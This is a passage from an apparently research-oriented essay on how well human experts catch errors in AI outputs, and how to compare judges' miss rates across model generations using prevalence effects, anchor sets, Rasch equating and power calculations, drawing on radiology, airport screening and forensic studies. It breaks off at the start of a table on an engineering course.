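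But trained people working at their own pace seem to miss rare targets too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in airport security officers. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and records, and added them to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a clinic over nine months. Even with the added cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

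| | Hidden in routine work (about 1% cancers) | Announced session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases recalled | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in routine work, but all six readers in the later session found seven of them, so those seven were visible under the right conditions. The readers marked the location of the lesions in both settings.

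The cause of the difference is less certain than its size. If the radiologists had only raised their threshold for recalling a woman, a 30% miss rate at the later session's d′ would have come with a false alarm rate of about 10%, but the actual rate was 20%. With 50 healthy cases, this could be chance, or the radiologists may also have searched less carefully. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation with an experiment on 60 members of the public.

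Evans and colleagues also changed two things at once, because the session with more cancers was the one without real patients. They argue that radiologists should be more motivated when a patient is at risk, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. But recalling a healthy woman in a study does no harm, and that alone could make radiologists recall more. Which change had the effect matters little to someone planning a test, because an announced session with many errors normally differs from routine work in both ways.

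Some of the prevalence effect is rational. To get the most verdicts right, a judge should reject an output only if the level of suspicion it raises is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as common among flawed outputs as among correct ones, where *p* is the error prevalence. This ratio is 1 when half of the outputs are flawed and 9 when 10% are. For a judge with a d′ of 1.81, the best threshold gives a miss rate of 18% at 50% prevalence and 62% at 10%, although the judge is equally good at telling flawed from correct work in both cases.

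A test in which half of the outputs are flawed is therefore likely to overstate how many errors experts catch in work that is mostly right. If the miss rates from Evans and colleagues applied to 10,000 outputs containing 100 errors, researchers relying on such a test would expect experts to miss 12 errors, but the experts would miss 30. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments used images, not proofs or treatment plans.

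Making errors rarer in the test takes much more of physicians' time. At a prevalence of 5%, a physician has to read 400 plans to see 20 flawed ones, which takes more than 190 hours at 29 minutes each. A faster solution is to run the main test with many errors and give a second group of physicians the same flawed plans at a lower prevalence, divided so that each person sees only a few. Comparing the two groups shows roughly how much the main test overstates the judges' accuracy. Prevalence should then stay fixed in later rounds. Better models make fewer errors, and if prevalence fell as a result, judges could miss a larger share of errors for that reason alone.

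### Pay and feedback

When errors are rare, paying the physicians equally for each right verdict rewards them for accepting nearly everything. If 10% of the plans are flawed, catching an error would have to pay nine times as much as a correct acceptance to restore the threshold that would be best if half the plans were flawed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards were unequal, although prevalence still affected them more than rewards did. Too large a bonus for catching errors would make the panel more suspicious than physicians normally are. The payments should therefore reflect how serious it is at work to accept a flawed plan or reject a sound one, and the physicians should know the payment rates beforehand.

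Feedback during the test can also change the threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and others tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect in 2007, and only one helped. The experimenters inserted bursts of images in which targets were common and told people after each one whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Feedback after each plan would likewise train the judges while the researchers are trying to measure them, so it should wait until the session is over. It is still worth giving, partly because physicians who disagree with a label may turn out to be right, but it reveals the answers, which limits how far those plans can be reused.

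### An announced test: PERFORMS

PERFORMS has tested British mammogram readers for more than 30 years. Chen, James and colleagues explain in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* that readers receive 60 cases twice a year and know they are taking a test. A biopsy has confirmed every cancer. A case counts as normal only if a mammogram three years later was still clear, and a panel of ten experienced radiologists checks whether each case is suitable. Readers work at their usual workstations and see the correct answers after submitting their own. The organisers offer training to readers whose scores are unusually low compared with their colleagues' scores.

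Few professions have a test like this. The cases are deliberately difficult, and cancer is far more common in the test than among the women who come for screening, so a reader's score can't be used to estimate the share of cancers they miss at work. The score is mainly useful for comparing readers with one another.

Even those comparisons predict real performance only weakly. Among 452 readers in England, the correlation between cancer detection in the test and in actual screening was 0.18. Readers with unusually low test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for the others. Both measures are noisy, which lowers the correlation. A reader who had seen the minimum of 4,500 women in three years would have found only about 35 cancers. Official *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* tells senior radiographers to compare their test results with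 their real-life figures every year. A panel that judges AI work should do the same wherever later outcomes are available.

### Hidden test items: threat image projection

Airports test baggage screeners during their normal work. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examines this method. Many countries require it, partly to identify screeners who detect too few threats. In the United States, screeners who fall below a set standard in any month must take more training.

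The projected images sometimes contain visible artifacts or show an object packed in an impossible way. Screeners could learn to recognise such images, which would inflate their detection rate. Planted errors in AI work carry a similar risk. If someone rewrites a sentence of a treatment plan to include a wrong dose, and the style differs slightly from the rest, an attentive physician may notice the style rather than the dose.

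Hidden items can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters, and added extra trials that always contained one of the two. When 80% of these extra targets were the same letter, students also found more of that letter in the ordinary trials (78.9%, up from 70.5%). The rate for the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Students found more targets even when the extra trials looked exactly like the ordinary ones and gave no feedback.

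Planting errors can train experts to find those errors, which is useful in airport security but can distort a measurement. Becker and colleagues mention research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than those without it. A hospital that mostly plants wrong doses would probably make its physicians better at finding wrong doses, and the test would then overstate how well they handle everything else. Researchers can limit this by planting many kinds of error and keeping the total number small. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, which they considered too little to matter, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case.

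### Fingerprint examiners

Research on fingerprint examiners includes announced and hidden tests. An examiner compares a print from a crime scene with one taken from a known person and decides whether the same finger made both, or calls the comparison inconclusive. In the accuracy studies, the researchers know the true source of every print, and the examiners know they are in a study. Bradford Ulery and others published a large study of this kind in 2011. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* reports that such studies have produced few false identifications and substantially more wrong exclusions.

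A later study had 226 examiners make 12,279 decisions on 526 pairs of palm prints. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* gives the study's rate of false identifications as 0.7% and its rate of wrong exclusions as 9.5%. A false identification is like accepting a flawed output, since the examiner endorses a wrong match. Examiners reject many true matches to avoid this error, perhaps because it can send an innocent person to prison.

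In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave each of 72 fingerprint examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". Judges of AI work may well be just as inconsistent, and researchers can find out by showing each judge a few outputs twice, some months apart.

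Forensic laboratories also have to take regular proficiency tests to keep their accreditation, and most of these tests are announced. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that the samples arrive with different packaging and paperwork from real evidence, and cites research suggesting that the tests are too easy and that analysts behave differently when taking them. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibrating an instrument. Passing doesn't guarantee accurate results in the field, but failing rules out any claim to accuracy.

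The Houston Forensic Science Center submits made-up cases to six of its own sections, including fingerprints. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre first studied the way each section receives its evidence, so that the samples would look like ordinary casework. These cases test the whole laboratory, which makes them realistic, but a good result may be due to a colleague who corrected the examiner's mistake. To measure individual judges, researchers would have to record each verdict before anyone else reviews it.

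Test items should be easier to hide when experts review AI work, because the outputs often reach the reviewer through software that can insert a flawed one. That software must also stop the flawed output before anyone acts on it. In the mammogram study, the inserted cases had no official reading, and radiologists who tried to file a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test. A hospital would need a similar safeguard when a physician accepts a planted plan, because the error could then reach a patient.

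## Comparing results from one model generation to the next

Suppose a panel of physicians missed 20% of the errors in last year's AI treatment plans and misses 30% in this year's. Newer models may make mistakes that are harder to see, but this year's plans are also for different patients, and some of the physicians are new to the panel. Any of these changes could raise the miss rate by ten points, and the two percentages don't show which one did.

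Exam boards have the same problem. If marks go up, the students may be better or the questions may be easier. Test developers deal with this through a set of methods called *equating*. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces these methods back to an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. In a test of judges, the experts correspond to the students and the flawed outputs to the questions.

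### What changes between rounds

A better model makes fewer mistakes on easy tasks, so more of its remaining mistakes are likely to be on hard ones. Say judges miss 10% of errors on easy tasks and 50% on hard tasks. If 80% of a model's errors are on easy tasks, the overall miss rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

If only 20% of the next model's errors are on easy tasks, it is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

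The miss rate has more than doubled, although the judges are exactly as good at each kind of task as before.

This is a real problem for a hospital using the newer model, because its physicians miss 42% of the errors, but it isn't evidence that the model's errors have become harder to spot on tasks of the same difficulty. Researchers can test for this by reporting easy and hard tasks separately, or by calculating the miss rate in both rounds for the same mix of tasks. If half of the errors in each round were on easy tasks and half on hard ones, the miss rate here would be 30% in both. Researchers have to classify the tasks by something other than the judges' results, such as how long a specialist needs to solve them. They can also compare only the questions that both models got wrong, as Wen et al. did in a study of training for human approval.

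Errors can change in kind as well as difficulty. The raters in the study by Dong and colleagues caught 51% of one kind of planted error and 40% of another, so a change in the mix of errors would also change the overall rate. Errors may also be harder to catch in longer outputs. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, an AI checker caught errors less often in longer answers, and length accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the gap between the models that wrote them. The result may not hold for physicians, but it is a good reason to record the length of every output.

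Researchers often have to change the tasks along with the model, because a strong model gets nearly all of the old tasks right. They should still give each new model some of the old tasks. If judges miss more errors on those too, the new tasks can't be the only reason.

Judges' standards also change, even when the judges are the same people. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. They can choose the better answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had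 plenty of votes both early and late in the period.

Voters who stayed for at least a month became harsher, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so new arrivals explain only part of the increase. Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, since it was still 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question English prompts.

This drift could be seen only with the fixed models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, models improved enough that an average one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from the first. But the share of "both are bad" across all votes on the site went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so someone looking only at that share would have concluded that the answers had not improved.

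These voters were members of the public giving opinions, and the log identifies them only by network address, so votes attributed to one person may sometimes come from a whole office. Experts checking for errors may change their standards less, or in the other direction if they come to trust the models. But the voters' standard changed too much within 16 months to ignore in a test that is supposed to run for years.

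### Anchor sets, refreshed sets and overlapping judges

Researchers can separate these changes by keeping some outputs and judges the same across rounds. The *anchor set* is a group of outputs of known quality, some flawed and some correct, that they set aside in the first round and reuse in every later one. Each round also has a *refreshed set* of known-quality outputs from the current models. Some earlier judges return in each later round and read the same outputs as the new judges.

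| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor set, this round against an earlier one | The outputs | A change in the judges or the test conditions |
| Refreshed set against anchor set, within one round | The judges and the conditions | A change in the outputs or the tasks |
| Returning judges against new ones, on the same outputs | The outputs and the conditions | A change in who is on the panel |

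The comparison between the refreshed set and the anchor set is the most dependable, because the same physicians read both in the same weeks with the same tools. It shows whether the new errors are harder to catch, even if the panel has changed completely since the first round.

Test developers have long used common questions to link editions of a test. The SAT, a US university admissions test, began doing so in 1941. International school assessments also reuse answers to compare marking between rounds. In each round of TIMSS, a mathematics and science test, markers also score a sample of answers from the previous round. According to the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items*, the new scores in fourth-grade mathematics matched the old ones 97% of the time on average.

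Average agreement can hide problems with particular items. In the 2011 round of the reading assessment PIRLS, average agreement was 95%, but agreement on one question in Spain was only 53%. Agreement also doesn't show the direction of the changes. Markers who change 3% of scores are inconsistent, but the trend is unaffected if the changes cancel out. If all the changes are downward, reading ability will appear to have fallen. Researchers who reuse AI outputs should therefore report how many rejections became acceptances and how many acceptances became rejections.

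Chen and colleagues checked whether fixed references can remove a drift in human judgement. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, but most of the drift was common to all the models. Only the models were fixed, because visitors kept writing new questions. An anchor set for expert judges can be stricter because it also fixes the questions and answers.

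Moses repeats a long-standing recommendation that an anchor should have at least 20 items or make up 20% of the test. The anchor should also resemble the rest of the test in content and average difficulty. Anchor treatment plans therefore need the same mix of specialties, lengths and kinds of error as the plans they are compared with. The researchers should include at least 20 flawed plans, since correct plans don't count toward the miss rate.

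The anchors also have to be hard to recognise. Moses warns that examinees may not try as hard on anchor questions if they can identify them. Physicians could well recognise an older model's plan by its style or layout, so all plans should have the same format and appear in random order.

Equating also requires the same conditions for every version of a test, including instructions, timing and permitted aids. Those conditions will be hard to keep constant over several years. If a drug database adds an AI assistant between two rounds, the physicians may catch more errors in the anchor set even if their own skill hasn't improved. The researchers can't ban every new tool forever, because the test would no longer resemble the job. A reasonable compromise is to have part of the panel use the old tools for one round while the rest use the new ones.

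If nobody kept an anchor set, researchers can try to adjust for differences between the panels, such as years of experience. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) notes that such adjustments may be unreliable when the relationship between the background variable and the test score differs between the groups. It probably would differ here, because ten years of practice before AI systems arrived may prepare a physician differently from ten years that include using them daily.

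### When the panel changes

Having some of the same judges score each generation matters because one strict new judge can hide a real change. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI system that interviews job applicants by video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 for problems such as delays and frozen video. One reviewer took part throughout, and a stricter one joined in May and scored about half of the recordings from then on.

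The stricter reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. The AI system's average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had scored each recording, the rise was 0.102 a month. The scores from the reviewer who had been there all along rose by a similar amount, 0.124 a month.

They recommend assigning part of every batch to two reviewers and having at least one reviewer work on every batch. Relying on a single person for this continuity is risky because that person may leave. For a panel of 30 physicians, I expect it would be more practical for a third to a half to return each time, but no evidence supports a particular share.

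A single correction for strictness isn't enough. The new reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than the other about delays but only 0.13 stricter about conversation structure, and flagged fewer critical failures. The overall gap between the two ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches. Physicians may likewise differ a lot on whether a plan is too vague but hardly at all on whether a dose is wrong.

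Overlap doesn't reveal a drift that all the judges share. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both reviewers had become more lenient, their data would look the same as if the AI system had improved. The votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that shared drifts happen. Zhang and Esposito could have tested for one by having the reviewers score some of the March recordings again in August, as an anchor set.

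### Putting two rounds on one scale

Comparing percentages becomes awkward when judges, outputs and the amount of overlap all vary. Item response models, which are standard in educational testing, handle this by giving every judge and every error a position on the same scale. The simplest is the Rasch model:

P(error caught) = logistic(judge skill − error difficulty)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−*x*), turns any number *x* into a probability. Here *x* is the judge's skill minus the error's difficulty, measured in units called logits, and the probability is the judge's chance of catching the error. That chance is 50% when *x* is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 27% when it is −1.

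The probabilities depend only on the difference between skill and difficulty, so adding one to every skill and every difficulty would leave them unchanged. As a result, when two rounds share neither judges nor outputs, a weaker panel cannot be distinguished from a set of harder errors. Shared outputs solve this because an error that has not changed should have the same difficulty in both rounds.

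Suppose the physicians in round 1 catch 80% of the errors in a set of plans, and the researchers keep those plans as anchors. In round 2, a partly new panel catches 73% of the errors in the anchors and 50% of the errors in new plans. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the physicians on each panel are equally skilled and the errors within each set are equally difficult.

1. Put the difficulty of the anchors at 0. The scale needs a zero somewhere, and the choice has no effect on the comparison.
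2. The skill of the first panel is the number whose logistic is 80%, which is 1.39.
3. The second panel caught 73% of the same errors, so its skill is about 1.0. It is weaker by 0.39.
4. The second panel caught 50% of the new errors, so their difficulty equals the panel's skill, 1.0.
5. The first panel would have caught logistic(1.39 − 1.0), or about 60%, of the new errors.

The miss rate rose from 20% to 50%. It would have risen to 40% with the original panel, so harder errors account for 20 of the 30 percentage points and the weaker panel accounts for the other 10. A researcher who had only the new plans would have attributed the whole increase to the AI.

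In a real analysis, each judge has their own level of skill and each error has its own difficulty. Researchers can estimate all of these from both rounds at once, or fit each round separately and then shift the second scale until the anchors line up. Separate fits let them check whether any anchor has moved differently from the others. If nineteen anchors keep their positions and one becomes much easier, something specific to that anchor has probably changed, such as a news story appearing about the drug it involves. Researchers should decide in advance how large a shift disqualifies an anchor, since otherwise they could pick the anchors that give the result they want.

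This model has two serious weaknesses. The first is that "skill" in the formula includes readiness to reject, so physicians who merely come to trust AI plans more will look less skilled. The correct plans in the anchor set help to distinguish greater trust from lower skill. In the example, suppose the first panel rejected 10% of the correct anchors, which gives a d′ of 2.12. If the second panel rejected only about 6.5% of them, its d′ is also 2.12, so it had only become more willing to accept plans. If it still rejected 10%, it had become worse at telling correct plans from incorrect ones.

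Researchers can also build this difference into the statistical model. A many-facet Rasch model has a separate term for each rater's severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes one for people who rate hate speech, in which a more severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful. Severity is constant in the usual versions of these models, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) argues that a rater's severity may vary between the subjects being rated, and that the order in which the rater sees them may also matter.

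The second weakness is that the method gives each judge a single skill level. According to a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, NCME (2025), current methods of this type need a test that measures a single ability, or something close to it. Finding a wrong dose and finding a flawed statistical argument may well be different abilities. If an older model mostly got doses wrong and a newer one mostly misreads studies, the anchors will show how well the panel finds wrong doses but reveal little about how well it finds other errors. Calculating results separately for each kind of error is then better, although it leaves fewer verdicts in each group.

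The refreshed errors will become harder than the original anchors over time. Once judges catch nearly all of the anchor errors, the anchors hardly distinguish a good panel from an excellent one. Researchers can move some refreshed outputs into the anchor set after each round, but every new link adds uncertainty. If each link has a standard error of 0.15 logits, a chain of four links has a standard error of 0.30. Keeping a few of the hardest original anchors helps by providing a direct connection to the first round.

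### Memory and leaks

A physician who remembers an anchor plan can reject it without finding the error again. This would hide a decline in the judges' accuracy and make the new outputs look harder to judge by comparison. Radiologists have studied this problem because they often read the same scans twice to compare two ways of displaying them.

*Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviews this research. People recognised medical images slightly better than chance after gaps of a few minutes to a few days, and one study found no conscious memory of them after 50 days. People can remember other kinds of pictures for longer, and images they still recognised after a month could stay with them for a year. The review also examines 68 experiments in which memory could have affected the results. The median gap between readings was 14 days, and six experiments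 had no gap.

Longer gaps are easy to find in other studies. *Bringing light to the reading room*, which tested whether radiologists read scans as well in a bright room, left more than six months between readings. Rounds of an AI test will usually be at least that far apart. But someone who spends half an hour on a treatment plan and works out why it would harm the patient will probably remember it much better than a scan, so the gaps used in radiology are at best a lower limit on the gap needed.

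It is safer not to show any physician the same output twice, because they may remember it. Researchers can divide the anchor set into two halves, A and B, of similar difficulty. In round 1, half of the physicians read A and the other half read B. In round 2, the returning physicians swap halves, and new physicians can read either one. The panel as a whole then judges every anchor in both rounds. With more than two rounds, researchers need to divide the set into more parts.

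Leaks are harder to control. An anchor could end up in a training course, a published paper or the data for an AI tool that physicians use to look things up. As with memory, the catch rate on the anchors would rise while the rate on the refreshed set stayed the same, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the panel had improved and the new errors had become harder. Leaked anchors will move away from the others on the scale, unless all of them leak at once and there are no unleaked anchors left for comparison.

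Researchers should hold back a few anchors in each round and show them only to a small group of judges under supervision. They should publish anchors only after retiring them, and give no feedback on any that are still in use. They also need to recheck the labels before every round, because a plan that followed the guidelines in 2024 may contradict them in 2027.

### Undetected errors per 100 outputs

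A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. The number that do is

undetected errors per 100 outputs = 100 × (share of outputs with errors) × (miss rate)

If a model is wrong 30% of the time and judges miss 20% of its errors, six errors in every 100 outputs go undetected. If the next model is wrong 8% of the time and the judges miss 50% of its errors, four go undetected. Although the judges have become much worse at catching errors, people who rely on the approved work are still better off. The judges would have to miss more than 75% of the second model's errors before more got through than with the first.

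But the judges now remove only four errors per 100 outputs, down from 24 with the older model, for about the same amount of reading. A manager might reasonably ask whether the physicians' time would be better used elsewhere. If the errors the newer model still makes are the dangerous ones, though, removing four could be worth more than removing 24 trivial ones, so the researchers should also record how serious each error is.

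The total number of plans approved with errors also depends on how much people use the model. A hospital that produced 1,000 plans with the older model would have approved 60 with errors. If it uses the newer model for 2,000 plans, it will approve 80 with errors. The figure of four may be too low if errors were more common in the test than they are at work.

The results should include both the number of undetected errors per 100 outputs, which shows the risk to people who depend on the work, and the miss rate, which shows how much protection the review gives. The miss rate matters most if a later model turns out to be less reliable than expected.

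### How many verdicts a round needs

A test can miss a decline because the test is too small. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, a guide for radiology, says researchers should choose the size of the difference they want to detect when they plan the study. Ideally it is the smallest difference that would matter in practice, but they often have to settle for a larger one because of cost. They usually aim for a *power* of at least 80%, meaning at least an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size if it exists.

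Say the researchers want to detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. If every verdict is independent, the number of verdicts on flawed outputs that they need in each round is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

Verdicts from the same physician are not independent, however, because a careful physician does better on all the plans. If each physician judges 20 flawed plans and the correlation between two verdicts from the same person is 0.05, the researchers have to multiply the 290 verdicts by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. They then need about 565 verdicts, which takes 29 physicians. If each physician also judges 20 correct plans and each plan takes 29 minutes, one round requires about 560 hours of reading, not counting any anchors. A panel of 12 physicians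 with the same workload could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if it reached about 36% or more.

Even 565 verdicts are enough only if the physicians read different flawed plans. If all 29 physicians read the same 20 flawed plans, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same plan is 0.2, power falls from about 80% to about 30%. With 145 flawed plans, each judged by four physicians, power is about 70%. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, so researchers should first estimate the real one from a small trial.

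Radiologists call such designs multi-reader multi-case studies. In a *fully crossed* design every reader sees every case, while in a *split-plot* design groups of readers see different cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires studies with several readers and cases before it evaluates new imaging products for the market. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* cites advice to use at least four readers if the results are meant to apply to other readers and cases. Four would be far too few here. Imaging studies usually compare two methods with the same readers and the same scans, so many differences cancel out, an advantage that two rounds with new outputs lack.

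The anchor set contains the same errors each time, but it still needs plenty of verdicts. If 29 physicians each judge only five flawed anchors, for a total of 145 verdicts, the miss rate on the anchors could rise by ten percentage points without the researchers noticing. They might then report that the judges had not changed, when they had too few verdicts to tell. A noisy anchor can also make the adjustment less accurate. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) points out that using an anchor score with a lot of measurement error may not fully correct for differences in ability between groups.

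### A rule for declaring a decline

With several miss rates, two sets of outputs and many kinds of error, some number will nearly always have become worse. Zhang and Esposito's study shows how much can depend on the choice of analysis. They looked at trends in nine groups of problems, and five were significant at the 5% level. A common correction for testing nine things at once left four, and a stricter correction left one. Researchers should therefore write down their rule before they see any verdicts. For the treatment plans, it could look like this:

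| Refreshed set | Anchor set | What the researchers declare |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate clearly up, d′ clearly down | Miss rate and d′ both within a margin set beforehand | A decline, because the outputs are harder to judge |
| Miss rate clearly up, d′ clearly down | Miss rate clearly up, d′ clearly down | A decline, at least partly because the judges have changed |
| Miss rate clearly up, d′ clearly down | Any other result | A decline of unknown cause |
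| Miss rate clearly up, d′ not clearly down | Any result | More missed errors, but no proven loss of discrimination |
| Miss rate not clearly up | Any result | No decline shown |

"Clearly" means that the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero, after allowing for chance differences between judges and between outputs. The anchors count as unchanged only if the whole interval lies within the margin, which could be five points for the miss rate. A non-significant result isn't enough. When the refreshed set shows no decline in accuracy, the researchers should still report the largest rise in the miss rate that is consistent with the data, since an interval from −2 to +12 points leaves room for a much larger rise than one from −2 to +3.

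The requirement for d′ is hard to meet. If false alarms stay at 10%, a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% lowers d′ from 2.12 to 1.81. With 580 verdicts on flawed plans and 580 on correct ones in each round, researchers have only about a 40% chance of showing that fall. In many rounds they would see more missed errors but be unable to prove why. I think that is acceptable as long as they report the rise as prominently as they would if they had proved its cause, because a hospital has to deal with the missed errors either way.

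Repeating the test increases the chance of a false alarm about the judges. Even if their true miss rate never changes, each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise. Over ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is about 22%. The researchers can treat the first significant rise as provisional until another round confirms it. They should also compare each round with the first, because a decline of three points per round might never be significant between consecutive rounds but would add up to 12 points after four.

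To let others check the conclusion, a published round should give the number of flawed and correct outputs in each set, the models and tasks they came from, and how the researchers established the labels. It should also describe the judges, including how many had taken part before, what they knew about the share of errors, and how much time and which tools they had. Studies often omit such details. Haygood and colleagues found that 36 of the 68 radiology experiments they examined left out at least one of three basic facts about how the researchers had dealt with memory.

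The most useful thing to publish is the full list of verdicts, with a code for each judge and each output. Readers can then recalculate the miss rate, false alarm rate and d′ for both sets, or try a different model. The codes have to stay the same from round to round so that readers can track the anchors and returning judges while the anchor texts stay secret. The rule should be public from the start, with its date and every later change.

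## Studies that gave judges the work of successive models

As of October 2026, no laboratory, research institute or independent evaluator seems to publish regular measurements of how accurately experts judge AI work, though companies may keep such figures privately. The public evidence consists of a few studies that gave people work from more than one model generation, and some older research on machine translation, where judges had trouble keeping up with improving systems. Only a study of engineering students reports how many errors the judges found in each model's work.

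### OpenAI's physician panels

OpenAI has come closest to a series. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with those of successive models, reviewing 3,500 responses for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. The panel rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, above those of both the older models and the physicians. It also found fewer failures in the new model's answers, such as overlooking a warning sign or not asking the user for needed information.

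The physician-written answers are useful because they give every model the same reference, but nobody measures how accurately the panel judges the models. Suppose two models each make 20 serious mistakes in 100 answers. If the physicians miss 25% of the older model's mistakes and 50% of the newer model's, they will record 15 for the older model and 10 for the newer one, and the newer model will seem a third safer. GPT-5.5 Instant may well be much better than its predecessors, but the panel's ratings can't show how much of the improvement is real.

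Approval rates have the same weakness. Before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for medical professionals, doctors tested 6,924 conversations in their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Assuming the doctors never rejected a good response, the same approval rate would result if about 0.6% of the responses were faulty and the doctors caught 70% of those, or if about 4% were faulty and they caught only 10%.

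OpenAI could find out fairly cheaply which is closer to the truth. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for the company, and it could measure their miss rate for each model generation by mixing a few hundred outputs of known quality into that work.

### HealthBench and the limits of editing

An earlier OpenAI result looks more like a loss of expert ability. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models handle realistic medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria for grading the replies. OpenAI also had doctors write replies, and some of them started from model answers that they could edit. These doctors improved the answers of September 2024 models but not those of April 2025 models.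 Doctors who worked without model answers scored lowest.

This experiment measured how well physicians improve answers, which takes more than judging them. The results therefore do not show that the physicians could no longer see what was wrong with the newer answers. To improve an answer, a physician has to notice a fault, know a better answer, write it in a way that meets the criteria and leave the good parts alone. If a physician correctly added a missing warning but then cut a long-winded paragraph that satisfied two other criteria, the score would fall even though the physician had judged the answer correctly.

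The score would also stay the same if there were nothing to correct. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because OpenAI's o3, one of the April 2025 group, scored only 0.60 out of 1, so its answers still left a lot to improve by the benchmark's standards. But the physicians may not have shared those standards. An unchanged score could therefore come from a judge who sees every medical error or from one who sees none.

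Another difficulty is that GPT-4.1 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades agreed with one another. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't show that the grades were accurate, and GPT-4.1 could still give higher grades to answers in its own style. Physicians who reworded such an answer would then lose points for style. Doctors wrote the specific grading criteria, which should keep this effect small.

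OpenAI kept the benchmark and the grading method the same between the two dates while the models changed, so HealthBench is a reasonable way to compare the models. To test judges with it, OpenAI would have to ask the physicians which answers contain a medical error before letting them edit anything, and compare their verdicts with labels from another source.

The later version, HealthBench Professional, covers the work of clinicians, such as consultations and documentation. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 46.2, 45.9 and 48.1, and GPT-5.4 reached 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, The Decoder reports. These scores are even weaker evidence about judging, because they compare physicians and models as authors. A doctor who writes a worse answer than GPT-5.4 may still recognise a mistake in its answer. The tasks are also unusually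 hard, because about a third came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses and OpenAI gave the hardest conversations 3.5 times their normal share.

### Engineering students checking GPT-4 and o1

The most direct comparison comes from a Georgia Tech course on electric power systems that final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students typically take. *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes how students had to find, explain and correct the errors in ChatGPT's answer to a problem. The answer came from GPT-4 in autumn 2023 and from o1, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering, in spring 2025.

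| | Autumn 2023 | Spring 2025 |
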